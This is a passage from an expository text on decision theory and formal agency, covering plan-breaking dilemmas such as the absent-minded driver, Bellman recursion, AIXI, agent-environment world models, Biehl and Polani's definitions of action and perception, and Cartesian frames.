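The argument is stronger with more lectures. Suppose there are three, and attending each one has a payoff of -6 on the day and 10 after the course has ended. On each day, attending that day's lecture is worth -6 + 5 = -1 to the student, whatever she does on the other days. A sophisticated student therefore attends none and gets 0. But if she attends all three, the remaining payoffs are worth 3 to her on the first day, 6 on the second and 9 on the third. Every day, she prefers attending all three to attending none, so her selves are in the same position as Abelard and Eloise in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

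The difference is that her selves act at different times. By the third day she has attended the first two lectures and keeps their benefits even if she stays home, so skipping the last lecture is worth 10 and attending it is worth 9. McClennen would answer that an agent who reasons like this would never have attended both earlier lectures. His critics accept this but reply that she did attend them, and now has to choose between 9 and 10. This is again the disagreement over whether lost options matter, since McClennen wants her to compare 9 with the 0 she would have had as a different sort of agent.

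Another objection is that resoluteness is either unnecessary or irrational. If the student's resolve makes her prefer attending at m1, her preferences have changed and she has no conflict to overcome. If it does not, she acts against her own preference by attending. McClennen can reply that these preferences are about acts considered in isolation, and that someone may prefer an act as part of a plan without preferring it on its own. This plausibly describes how people keep resolutions, but it does not show that someone who stays home makes a mistake.

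Resoluteness can also be too demanding. In a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The money will be in your account before it is time to drink, so you gain nothing by drinking. A resolute agent forms the intention and then drinks. Most people find that absurd, and many doubt that anyone who knew all this could form the intention.

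Michael Bratman, whose theory of plans gives intentions a similar stability, suggested a test that treats the two cases differently. An agent may stick to a plan against a present temptation if, looking back at the end, she would be glad she did and would regret giving in. The student will be glad once the 10 arrives, but the toxin drinker will wish he had kept the money and stayed well. The test's weak point is its choice of endpoint. Halfway through the lecture the student may well regret coming, and Bratman has to explain why her judgement a month later counts for more than her judgement then.

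### The absent-minded driver

Conflicts between plan and action can also appear when the agent's tastes stay the same. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described such a case in 1997. A driver on his way home passes two intersections that look the same, and at the second he will not remember passing the first. He gets 0 if he exits at the first, 4 if he exits at the second, which is the way home, and 1 if he never exits.

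The driver's record is the same at both intersections, so he has to use the same rule at both. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p each time, his expected payoff is

4p(1 - p) + p² = 4p - 3p².

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, as Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* works out.

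The conflict arises when the driver reaches an intersection and reconsiders. Under his rule he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so he should believe that he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He always knew that he would come to an intersection, so arriving at one gives him no new information. Aumann, Hart and Perry note in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) that absent-mindedness can change probabilities in this way without new information.

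Suppose he now chooses a new probability q for the rest of the journey. If he is at the first intersection, he expects 4q - 3q². If he is at the second, he expects 4(1 - q) + q = 4 - 3q. Weighted by his beliefs, the total is

(3/5)(4q - 3q²) + (2/5)(4 - 3q).

The expected payoff is highest at q = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3, so changing the rule looks like an improvement. But a driver who reasons this way will do so at the first intersection he reaches, and a rule of 1/3 is worth only 1 over the whole journey, less than the 4/3 he started with. He could instead choose the rule that he would not want to revise by this method, which is to continue with probability 4/9. That rule is worth 32/27, about 1.19, still less than the original plan.

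Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox here. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann and colleagues deny that there is one, although they agree that the considerations at the two stages differ. They argue that the driver at an intersection controls only what he does there, so he should treat what he does at the other intersection as given.

The calculation changes if he takes it as given that he continues with probability p at the other intersection. If he is at the first, continuing instead of exiting raises his expected payoff by 4(1 - p) + p = 4 - 3p. If he is at the second, continuing lowers his payoff by 3. He assigns these two cases probabilities 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p), so the expected gain and loss balance when 4 - 3p = 3p, which gives p = 2/3. If p were lower, he would want to continue for certain, and if it were higher, he would want to exit for certain. The original plan is therefore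 the only rule he has no reason to depart from at an intersection. It is an equilibrium between the driver at one intersection and the driver at the other.

The reply removes the conflict, but it gives the driver little guidance about what to do at the intersection. At p = 2/3 he expects 1.6 whether he exits, continues or tosses a weighted coin. He has no reason to change the plan, and his only reason to follow it is that he could not stably expect anything else of himself. The reply also assumes that his choice at the other intersection stays fixed while he thinks. Since he cannot tell the two intersections apart, any argument that changes his choice at one would change it at the other, and it is not obvious that he should treat the result of his own reasoning as outside his control.

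## Decision processes built from records of actions and percepts

The absent-minded driver must choose one rule and follow it wherever his information is the same. AI theorists likewise describe every agent as a rule that turns records of actions and percepts into actions. They describe the rest of the world as a second rule, which turns records and actions into percepts.

### Two rules and what they produce

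At each step, the agent takes an action a from a finite set and receives a percept e, made up of an observation o and a numerical reward r. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions move its motors or send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its rewards come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

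If x is the record so far, xae is the record one step later. Two conditional probabilities then describe everything that can happen:

- The policy π(a | x) is the probability that the agent takes action a after record x.
- The environment ν(e | x, a) is the probability of percept e after record x and action a.

Multiplying them in turn gives the probability of any record:

P(a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁, a₂) · …

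Suppose the student's confirmation also names the lecturer, who is equally likely to be good or bad. If the student signs up with probability 0.8 and would attend a good lecturer's course with probability 0.9, the record "sign up, good lecturer, attend" has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Neither rule alone gives records a probability. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. If the student has two actions, the environment's probabilities for the first step add up to 2, because the percept probabilities add up to 1 for each action.

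### Working out values backwards

The *value* of a policy after a record is the expected sum of the rewards still to come. If the process ends after some last step, every value after that step is 0, and the earlier values follow one step at a time:

V(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) · Σₑ ν(e | x, a) · [r + V(xae)]

This is the Bellman equation. It averages the next reward plus the value of the longer record, over the actions the agent might take and the percepts it might get. To find the best policy, one replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

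V*(x) = maxₐ Σₑ ν(e | x, a) · [r + V*(xae)]

In the new version of the student's example, signing up is a loss of 1 and attending is a loss of 6, as before, but attending brings a gain of 10 only if the lecturer is good. She now counts every gain and loss in full, whenever it comes. At the second step, attending is worth 4 with the good lecturer and -6 with the bad one, so she would attend in the first case and stay home in the second. The two cases are worth 4 and 0, which average 2, so signing up is worth 2 - 1 = 1. Declining is worth 0, so she should sign up.

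Hutter (2012) notes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the maximum and the average have to alternate in the order of events, and compares this to how a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's. If the student had to decide whether to attend before hearing who the lecturer was, attending would be worth the average of 4 and -6, which is -1. She would stay home whoever the lecturer turned out to be, and signing up would waste 1.

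The recursion also assumes that the agent at the second step maximizes the same remaining sum it used to plan at the first step. The original student violates this assumption by halving all later gains afresh at every moment. Leike avoids the problem by giving each numbered step a weight that does not change as time passes.

### Clocks and states

A policy that uses the whole record doesn't need to be given the step number, since the record's length supplies it. But records soon become too long to handle, so modellers usually replace them with a *state*, a summary of whatever in the record still matters. They may then have to add the step number explicitly, because a summary doesn't necessarily preserve the record's length.

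Suppose a student's bicycle is broken. Repairing it costs 3, and a working bicycle saves her 1 on every later day. If there is a fixed last day, she should repair it when at least four days remain after today and leave it when fewer than three do. The best action in the state "broken" therefore depends on how many days remain. With no last day and geometric discounting, she faces the same problem in a given state every day, so the best action depends only on the state. She should repair the bicycle at once if the discount factor is above 3/4, and never if it is below.

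With other weights, the best choice can depend on the date even when there is no last day. If day t has weight 1/t², one of the family of schemes that Leike lists, the student grows more patient over time. On day 1 the next day counts a quarter as much as the present one, and on day 10 it counts 83% as much. She does best to repair the bicycle on day 7. She plans this on day 1 and still agrees on day 7, so her earlier and later preferences do not conflict. The environment's rules can change over time as well. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) allows for this by giving the policy and the environment separate distributions for each step.

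A state can replace the record without loss if it gives the same probabilities for what comes next. In a *Markov decision process*, the last observation does this:

ν(e | x, a) = ν(e | o, a), where o is the last observation in x.

Most Atari video games meet this condition if the last four frames are treated as one observation. In a *partially observed* Markov decision process, the state obeys a similar rule, but the agent gets only indirect evidence about it. The agent can then summarize its record by the probability it assigns to each possible state. Every environment fits this description if entire records may serve as states, but those states don't summarize the record.

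Leike remarks that learning agents are not Markov themselves, since their actions depend on more than the last percept. The state of an environment that contains another learner must therefore usually include more than the last observation.

### AIXI

So far the agent has known the environment. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about it. It gives some probability to every environment that a computer program can describe, including random ones. An environment ν gets the weight 2^(-K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weighted sum of all these environments is the mixture ξ. AIXI applies the backward recursion to ξ as though it were the true environment. With a last step m, its action at step t is the one that achieves the first maximum in

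max Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁…e_m | a₁…a_m),

where the maxima run over the actions from step t to step m and the sums run over the percepts. Learning needs no separate mechanism. A program whose predictions contradict the record drops out of the mixture, and a program that predicted the record well gains weight relative to the others.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. Another agent may still earn more in a particular environment. The claim is nearly true by definition, because AIXI is the policy that maximizes this average, and the same holds for an agent that maximizes the average under a different prior. The prior also depends on the programming language, formally a universal Turing machine, used to measure program length. Leike discusses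 choices of machine that make AIXI perform badly.

AIXI is also impossible to build. Hutter described it in 2012 as "limit-computable", which would mean that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, without ever being able to confirm that it had. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not limit-computable. One obstacle is that no such program can always determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. They also showed that a version accepting any action within a small margin of the best one is limit-computable, if one defines its values by the recursion.

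A more basic limit is that AIXI may never learn the value of policies it does not follow. Leike proves that if the prior of such a Bayesian agent includes the true environment, the agent comes to predict the value of its own policy correctly, with probability 1. The theorem does not cover other policies. Suppose staying home gives a certain reward of 0.5 a day, while going out leads permanently either to a good place with a reward of 1 a day or to a bad one with a reward of 0. An agent that gives the good place a probability of 0.4 expects 0.4 a day from going out, so it stays home. It predicts its daily reward of 0.5 perfectly, but the probability it gives the good place stays at 0.4, because what happens at home is the same under both hypotheses. If going out would in fact lead to the good place, the agent gets half the reward it could have had and no evidence of the loss.

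Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats its policy as fixed whatever happens in the environment. Standard AIXI predicts only percepts, while other versions also predict the agent's own actions.

### Menus and agents in a decision process

A decision process contains a tree much like the ones in stit theory:

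| Tree of histories | Decision process |
|---|---|
| Moment at which the agent chooses | Record x |
| History | Endless sequence of actions and percepts |
| Menu | The sequences that extend x, divided by their next action |
| Choice | All the sequences that begin with x and then a |
| Strategy | Policy |

The stit rule that a choice cannot separate undivided histories holds automatically, because two sequences that share a longer record also share every action in it.

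Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, make the translation exact for Markov decision processes. They unroll the process into a tree, with a new moment for each visit to a state and a new cell for each available action, and replace Horty's dominance rule with a comparison of expected values. The process's best policies then correspond exactly to the best strategies in the tree.

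With probabilities, an agent can also see to it that an outcome has some chance of happening, even if it cannot guarantee the outcome. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent's cell contains two histories, h4 and h5, and a sentence H is true only on h4. The agent does not see to it that H is true, but because h4 has a probability of at least one half, it sees to it that H is at least 50% likely. Similarly, the student cannot ensure that she gets the good lecturer, but by signing up she can ensure an even chance of it.

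In the new tree, unlike in a stit tree, two situations that look the same to the agent are a single point, because they have the same record. This handles the case of the student who does not know whether her lecture is in the left-hand or the right-hand hall. She has one record and must choose one action for it, which may be "turn left" but cannot be "turn whichever way is correct". Actions also keep their names from one record to the next, so the model already includes the action types that some stit theorists wanted to add.

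Formal models usually treat other agents as part of the environment. Makarova and Abbas treat them as part of its randomness. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) keeps them separate by defining an environment that takes all the agents' actions at once and returns a percept to each agent. This definition has to specify what happens for every combination of actions, so it assumes that the agents are independent. When the two robots reach for one charger, for example, the modeller has to state the probability that each gets it.

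The agent is then just the distribution π, which is how *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) defines an agent. This definition counts agents differently from Murakami's, which treats the student who attends and the student who stays home as two agents. Here, a single policy that attends with probability one half can cover both. Conversely, two policies that differ only after records that never occur are different agents under this definition, although they produce the same series of choices.

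A policy also requires an *interface*, the sets of actions and observations through which the agent and its environment affect each other. Stit theory uses agents' names to keep the friend's menus out of the student's series. Here the interface keeps them out, because the friend's decisions are not among the student's actions. But the modeller has to choose the interface before defining a policy, and the theory gives no reason to choose one interface over another.

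### Three things to predict

Given an agent and an environment that interact, one can try to predict three different things. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish them as follows, leaving rewards aside:

- The *environment channel* gives future observations for any future actions one might feed in.
- The *agent channel* gives future actions for any future observations one might feed in.
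- The *joint process* gives the actions and observations that this agent and this environment will in fact produce together.

Each has its own notion of a state. Two records x and x′ are in the same state if they lead to the same predictions, which means:

- for the environment, P(observations | actions, x) = P(observations | actions, x′) for every future sequence of actions;
- for the agent, P(actions | observations, x) = P(actions | observations, x′) for every future sequence of observations;
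- for the joint process, P(actions and observations | x) = P(actions and observations | x′).

These states are the smallest summaries of the record that keep everything relevant to a given prediction. The three predictions require different summaries, and Baltieri and colleagues give an example in which the summaries differ enormously.

### A bit that resets or holds

The environment in the example contains a hidden bit. The agent has two actions. *Reset* replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and *hold* leaves it as it is. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong, say, 10% of the time.

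After a reset and a reading of 1, the bit is 1 with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If the agent holds and reads 1 again, the odds are multiplied by 9, giving 81 to 1 and a probability of 0.988. A third reading of 1 makes the odds 729 to 1 and the probability 0.9986. A reading of 0 would divide the odds by 9. If the agent holds once more, the chance of another 1 is 0.820 after one reading of 1, 0.890 after two and 0.899 after three. This chance approaches 0.9 but never reaches it, so each additional reading of 1 changes the prediction. Because the agent can hold any number of times in a row, the environment channel needs infinitely many states, even though the environment contains only one bit.

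The agent is much simpler. It is a controller with three modes:

- In mode α it resets, then goes to β.
- In mode β it holds, then goes to γ if the reading is 1 and back to α if it is 0.
- In mode γ it holds, then goes back to α.

The agent channel has exactly three states, one per mode. Both β and γ lead to a hold, but they are distinct because, after a reading of 1, the controller holds again from β and resets from γ.

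The joint process has five states. In α, the agent is about to reset the bit, so what it was no longer matters. In β and γ, the earlier readings still affect the next one:

| Mode | Action | Probability that the bit is 1 | Chance of reading 1 | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | reset | irrelevant | 0.5 | β |
| β, after reading 1 | hold | 0.9 | 0.82 | γ after 1, α after 0 |
| β, after reading 0 | hold | 0.1 | 0.18 | γ after 1, α after 0 |
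| γ, after reading 1, 1 | hold | 0.988 | 0.89 | α |
| γ, after reading 0, 1 | hold | 0.5 | 0.5 | α |

This controller never holds more than twice in a row, so the long runs of agreeing readings that make the environment channel infinite never occur. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that no simple formula gives the number of joint states from the numbers of environment states and agent states. Under extra assumptions, the number of joint states cannot exceed their product, but here that product is infinite.

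### What the records leave open

A *support-restricted* environment model avoids the infinity by predicting observations only for actions that the agent might take. Given any other action, the model returns a failure symbol at that step and every later one. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint process completely determines this restricted model. The model has at most one more state than the joint process, for permanent failure, and in the example it has six states.

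If two records agree on the probabilities of all future actions and observations, they agree on the probability of "action a, then observation o" and on the probability of action a. The proof divides the first by the second to get the probability of o after a, and repeats this step for longer sequences. This requires the agent to take a with positive probability, since otherwise the division is 0 by 0, which is undefined. Wyeth and Hutter face the same restriction when they extract an environment from a distribution over records, and they require every record to have positive probability.

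Recorded behaviour alone therefore does not determine what would have followed other actions. A second environment could match the first except that a third hold in a row sets the bit to 0. With the controller above, both environments would produce the same records with the same probabilities forever. Someone could learn from those records to predict them perfectly, using five states, without learning what a third hold does. Baltieri and colleagues apply this to research on what trained AI models represent, concluding that a compact summary learned from an agent's records may describe the interaction between agent and environment rather than the environment.

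A little randomness in the agent helps in principle. If the controller took the wrong action at random in one step out of a hundred, whatever its mode, every sequence of actions would have some chance of occurring, and unlimited records would show how the environment responds to each one. But a run of holds that needed ten mistakes would occur only about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so finite records would still provide very little evidence about long runs. The division also gives the environment's real response only if the agent acted on nothing outside the record. If a friend privately warned the student about dull lectures and she skipped those, attending would look better in her records than it is.

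The difficulty applies to agents too, since a policy includes responses to observations that may never occur. It causes no problem in the example because noisy readings eventually produce every sequence of 0s and 1s, so one can identify all three modes from the records. If the readings were perfect, a 0 after a reset would always be followed by another 0 after the hold, and nobody could find out what the controller does when a 0 is followed by a 1. Two controllers that differed only in that response would be different agents by definition, but nobody could distinguish them from their records in this environment.

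## Finding agents inside a physical world's trajectory

In a decision process, the modeller decides in advance which part is the agent and what passes between it and its environment. A physical world has no such division, just a state and a law that takes each state to the next, and the same law applies whether or not people are present. Finding an agent in such a world means saying which part is the agent and in what sense that part acts.

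The second task looks impossible at first, because it seems that an agent cannot make something happen if the laws of physics already determine it. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) addresses this puzzle in small artificial worlds, where one can write down the whole law and check what follows from it.

### Gliders

The best-known world of this kind is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. The *glider*, an arrangement of five cells, reappears every four steps, shifted diagonally by one cell. The cells themselves don't move, so the glider soon consists of entirely different cells and persists only as a pattern.

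In two 2014 papers, Randall Beer studied gliders using an idea from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living thing as a network of processes that keeps regenerating itself. Beer used this idea to work out where a glider ends and its surroundings begin, and then examined how the surroundings can affect the glider. Biehl considers this one of the most complete attempts at a formal definition of agents, but points out that Beer gave no general rule for which structures count. Hard cases, such as a structure that briefly stops regenerating itself, require further decisions.

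Collisions are another hard case. If two gliders collide and one comes out, a method that searches each time step separately will find two gliders before the collision and one after it, but it cannot tell whether the last glider is either of the first two. Biehl instead assesses whole stretches of space and time at once, so the criterion that picks out the entities must also determine which earlier and later stages belong together. In the series of choices, Murakami left this largely to the community.

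### Patterns, entities and actions

In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) describe a world by one variable for each place at each time, and by the probabilities of moving from one step to the next. A *spatiotemporal pattern* fixes the values of some of these variables and leaves the rest open. A glider's whole course is such a pattern, and so is a complete trajectory. There are far too many patterns for all of them to be interesting. A world of two bits has 729 over three steps, since each of its six variables can be 0, 1 or open. The modeller therefore has to choose a criterion, and an *entity* is a pattern that meets it.

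Biehl and Polani accept that no entity can make anything happen beyond what the world's law produces anyway. They look instead at which events people call actions. Nobody calls a sunrise an action, because its causes are well understood and easy to predict. People usually speak of actions when the causes lie hidden in something like an animal's body. Biehl and Polani therefore define an action as an event that nothing in the entity's surroundings could have predicted. An entity x acts at time t in a given trajectory if there is an entity y that meets four conditions:

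- y occurs in a different trajectory that has some chance of happening.
- At t, x and y occupy the same variables.
- At t, everything outside those variables is the same in both trajectories.
- At t+1, x and y differ.

Any observer outside the entity is part of its surroundings, so it is in the same state at t in both trajectories and cannot tell which of the two futures will follow. Even an observer that once knew the difference must have forgotten it by t.

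The definition can be illustrated with a toy world of two bits, a body M and an environment E that never changes. Two fair coin tosses set M and E at the start, and every possible sequence of values of M counts as an entity. Under one law, M copies E at each step. Under the other, M becomes M XOR E, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| M and E at the start | Course of M if it copies E | Course of M under XOR |
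|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 0 0 0 … | 0 0 0 0 … |
| 1, 0 | 1 0 0 0 … | 1 1 1 1 … |
| 0, 1 | 0 1 1 1 … | 0 1 0 1 … |
| 1, 1 | 1 1 1 1 … | 1 0 1 0 … |

If M copies E, any two trajectories with the same E at t have the same M at t+1, so the body never acts. Under XOR, the first two rows have the same environment, but the body is always 0 in one and always 1 in the other, so each body acts at every step. The bodies in the last two rows also act at every step.

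In stit theory, the cells of a menu share their entire past, as the student's alternatives at m0 do. In the toy world, an entity and its alternative must already differ at t, inside the body, because two trajectories that agree on both bits at t have the same future. The definition thus allows action in a deterministic world, but only if the model includes more than one possible starting state. If M and E were certain to start at 0, there would be a single trajectory and no actions.

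A body can also stop counting as acting because its environment records its state. Suppose M always keeps its value and E copies M at each step. The body acts at the first step, but from then on E reveals the value of M, so no alternative body fits the same surroundings. Although the body itself has not changed, whether it acts depends on how much information the rest of the world contains about it. This is odd in a theory of agency, since a person doesn't obviously stop acting when her friends can predict her every move.

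### When the environment does not determine the agent

Biehl and Polani prove a theorem about worlds that consist of two interacting processes, an agent and its environment. Some entity acts at t exactly when

H(M′ | E) > 0,

where M′ is the agent's state at t+1, E is the environment's state at t, and H measures how uncertain M′ remains once E is known. In the toy world, H is 0 if the body copies E and 1 bit under XOR. With n possible next states, it can be at most log n. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed this quantity in 2008 as a measure of *non-heteronomy*, meaning that the environment does not determine what the agent does.

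The entropy H can take a range of values, but under the definition of action a body either acts at a given step or doesn't. If M started at 1 with probability 0.99, the body in the XOR world would still act at every step, but H would be only about 0.08 bits.

The theorem concerns only the environment's present state, so an earlier environment may have determined what the body does. For example, if E's value is copied to M and a coin toss then resets E, the body keeps the copied value. That value can't be predicted from the present environment, so the body counts as acting, although it is only carrying out what the earlier environment imposed. Biehl and Polani mention a stricter version of the definition, which requires the surroundings to match over a whole interval before the action. This would exclude the case if the interval reached back far enough.

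The body bit always occupies the same variable, so it can act only by taking a different value there. Biehl and Polani call this a *value action*. In an *extent action*, the entity and its alternative occupy different variables at t+1, as would two gliders that moved to different places. Walking to the lecture instead of staying in bed is an extent action because it changes which parts of the world the student occupies. Ordinary models of an agent and its environment contain only value actions. Nobody has yet extended the entropy formula to extent actions, and Biehl and Polani leave open whether agents capable of them are superior.

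### Perception

Biehl and Polani count every influence of the surroundings on an entity as perception, whether or not the entity makes use of it. Their procedure for finding what an entity can perceive at t has four steps:

1. Take all the entities that are identical to it up to and including t and still exist at t+1.
2. Sort them into *branches* according to what they are like at t+1.
3. For each state of the surroundings that is compatible with the shared past, work out the probability of each branch.
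4. Group together the states of the surroundings that give the same probabilities. Each group is one perception.

In the toy world, the body has two possible perceptions at the first step under either law, because E = 0 and E = 1 lead to different next values of M. After that, only one value of E is compatible with the body's past, so the body has nothing left to distinguish. Under XOR, for example, E is 1 if M has changed and 0 if it has not. The two bodies therefore perceive the same amount, although only the XOR body acts.

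For two interacting processes, this procedure gives the usual definition of a sensor reading, in which two environment states give the same reading if they have the same effect on the agent's next state. The definition of a decision process assumes percepts, but this procedure derives them from the dynamics once someone has specified the entities.

The procedure gives a unique answer only if two entities with the same past can never have different futures within one trajectory. Otherwise the probabilities of the branches may not add up to 1. Parfit's case of brain division violates this condition if each patient's life, including the shared part before the operation, counts as an entity. One can still define perceptions by leaving out one of the patients, but the choice of patient is arbitrary and affects the result.

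### What the choice of entities decides

So far, every course of M has counted as an entity. Biehl proposes a stricter criterion, *complete local integration*, which requires every part of a pattern to make the other parts more probable. That is, however one splits the pattern into parts, the whole must be more probable than the product of the parts' probabilities. The idea is that parts of living things rarely occur without the rest. Soap bubbles also meet the criterion, which is meant to find entities in general, not only agents.

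The body in the XOR world fails this test. Its course 0101… has a probability of 1/4. Its values at even steps have a probability of 1/2, and so do its values at odd steps, because M returns to the same value every two steps. The product of these probabilities is also 1/4, so the two halves are independent, which means the course is not an entity and cannot act. The even half passes the test by itself, but it cannot act either because it has no value at odd steps. In the same world, then, the body acts at every step under one criterion and never under the other.

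If a new coin toss set M at every step, the definition would count the body as constantly acting. Biehl and Polani agree that random events should not count as an agent's actions, and they expect a good criterion to exclude them. Complete local integration does exclude this body, because the tosses are independent. A future account of goals might exclude other cases, although Biehl and Polani concede that a random number generator can help an agent reach a goal. They do not yet have such an account, so their definitions cover acting and perceiving but not the third thing they expect of an agent, pursuing a goal.

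### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames studies the many ways of dividing a set of possible worlds between an agent and an environment, rather than looking for the right entities. The theory represents the agent only as a set of possible choices and, as *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains, does not assume that the agent is an object that persists over time. It derives inputs, outputs and time from how those choices combine with the environment.

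*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set of worlds W as a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · maps each a in A and e in E to a world a·e. A frame can be drawn as a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's, and a world in every box. Because every box is filled, the two sides' options are independent in the stit sense. Two rows may contain the same world, whereas the cells of a menu never overlap.

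A set of slides, Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines what the agent of a frame can do about a set of worlds S:

- It can *ensure* S if some row lies entirely inside S, so that for some a, a·e is in S for every e.
- It can *prevent* S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It *controls* S if it can do both.
- It *observes* S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it has a further option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the result is in S and the same world as a₁ whenever it is not.

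In Garrabrant's example, the agent either carries an umbrella or does not, and the weather is either rain or sun. The agent controls whether it has the umbrella but does not observe the weather. If we add two more options, "carry it only in rain" and "carry it only in sun", the agent does observe the weather, because for any two of its options it has one that follows the first in rain and the second in sun. The model defines observation as having enough of these conditional options and does not include sensors.

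The definition of control is sensitive to which environments the model includes. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born, so every row contains the same world there. The agent then controls nothing, because it cannot ensure any set that leaves out the meteor world or prevent any set that includes it. Yet it can still do everything it could before in rain or sun. A modeller has to decide whether to include such columns, or ask what the agent controls assuming it exists.

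Swapping the rows and columns of a frame produces another frame. In the umbrella example, the weather then becomes the agent and can ensure rain. The two sides are mathematically interchangeable, so having a frame does not make something an agent in any ordinary sense.

The four trajectories of the XOR world also admit several frames. In one, the agent chooses the first value of M and the environment chooses E. In another, they swap roles. In a third, the agent chooses the first value of M and the environment chooses its second value, so E depends on both choices. In the first frame, the agent can ensure the value of M at every even step. The same division of choices exists in the world where M copies E, but there the agent can ensure nothing about M after the start. Drawing a frame is therefore easy, but the world's law still limits what its agent can do.

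### Frames at successive times

An agent in a frame can give up some of its options in two ways. The first is *committing*, in which the agent keeps only some of its rows. If the student promises never to sign up and then stay home, her frame loses the row for h2 and keeps those for h1 and h3. Garrabrant and colleagues call the agent with fewer rows a *subagent* of the original. Their theory does not yet include utilities or probabilities, so it can represent the student's promise but cannot explain why she should make it.

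The other way is *externalizing*, which moves a choice from the agent into the environment. Starting with a team, moving the other players' choices into the environment gives the perspective of one player. *Time in Cartesian Frames* applies the same operation to a single agent that has already made some of its choices.

In the example from *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third. At the start, Yosef has eight options, because there are two possible first digits and four ways his third digit can depend on Zoe's. Zoe has four options, because she can always write 0, always write 1, copy Yosef's first digit or reverse it. After Yosef picks the first digit, it becomes part of the environment. There are then four possible environments, one for each pair of first and second digits,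 and Yosef has 16 options, one for each way his third digit can depend on that pair.

Yosef gains options when he loses control of the first digit because each later option is a rule that also covers what he would do if that digit had been different. At the start, several of these rules lead to the same results, since he knows which first digit he will pick. Later, he can no longer ensure that the first digit is 0, but he observes the first two digits before he picks the third. In general, an agent controls less and observes more over time.

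Each time divides the histories into groups that agree up to that time, much like the moments of a stit tree. But the later frame covers all these groups at once, including those that Yosef's first choice has ruled out. For his later self, the first digit, like Zoe's, could have had either value. The model also represents Yosef from a given time onwards, rather than at a single instant. Later frames count as his because the model starts from his first frame, so it does not explain why the same person picks the first and third digits.

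### Is agency relative to a frame?

If one world can be divided in many ways, something may be an agent only relative to a particular division. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition requires a commitment that the system itself does not supply. The four commitments make up a *reference frame*, which is broader than a Cartesian frame.

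A modeller can often draw an agent's boundary in several places. A tool may or may not count as part of its user, and a random number generator may or may not count as part of the learning program that uses it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the modeller uses, since the system may be an agent under one set of variables but not under another.

The argument about goals relies on a result from research on inferring goals from behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every behaviour is optimal, so this reward function fits anything a system does. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C can likewise have the goal of doing so. Ruling out such empty goals requires another principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Similarly, a thermostat that follows a fixed rule responds differently to cold and heat, but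 it counts as adaptive only if adaptation doesn't require the rule itself to change.

Abel and colleagues offer these as philosophical arguments and do not yet have a formal definition of reference frames or a proof. The toy world supports part of their case, because which part of it counts as acting depends on where we draw the boundary between entity and environment. Where M copies E, the body M never acts. If E is the entity and M its environment, E acts once, at the first step, before M has copied it. In the XOR world, E counts as acting at every step even though it never changes, because E cannot be inferred from M's current value.

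But once a modeller has fixed the boundary and the definition of action, the world's law determines the answer. Similarly, a car's speed depends on a reference frame, but its speed relative to the road is still a fact about the car. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that a choice is necessary. They suggest choosing the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour, and if such a principle can be defended, the choice is not arbitrary.

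### Grounding agency in a system's own dynamics

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to separate what a system does from how an observer describes it. They do not discuss Abel and colleagues' argument, but their proposal would limit where that argument applies, because it looks for variables that the system itself uses. A cell contains an enormous number of molecules, yet its signalling network responds to only a few distinctions among them. Horibe and Suzuki call this *internal coarse-graining*. They use the term *downward causation* when the resulting large-scale variables restrict how the small parts can behave, without adding any new physical force.

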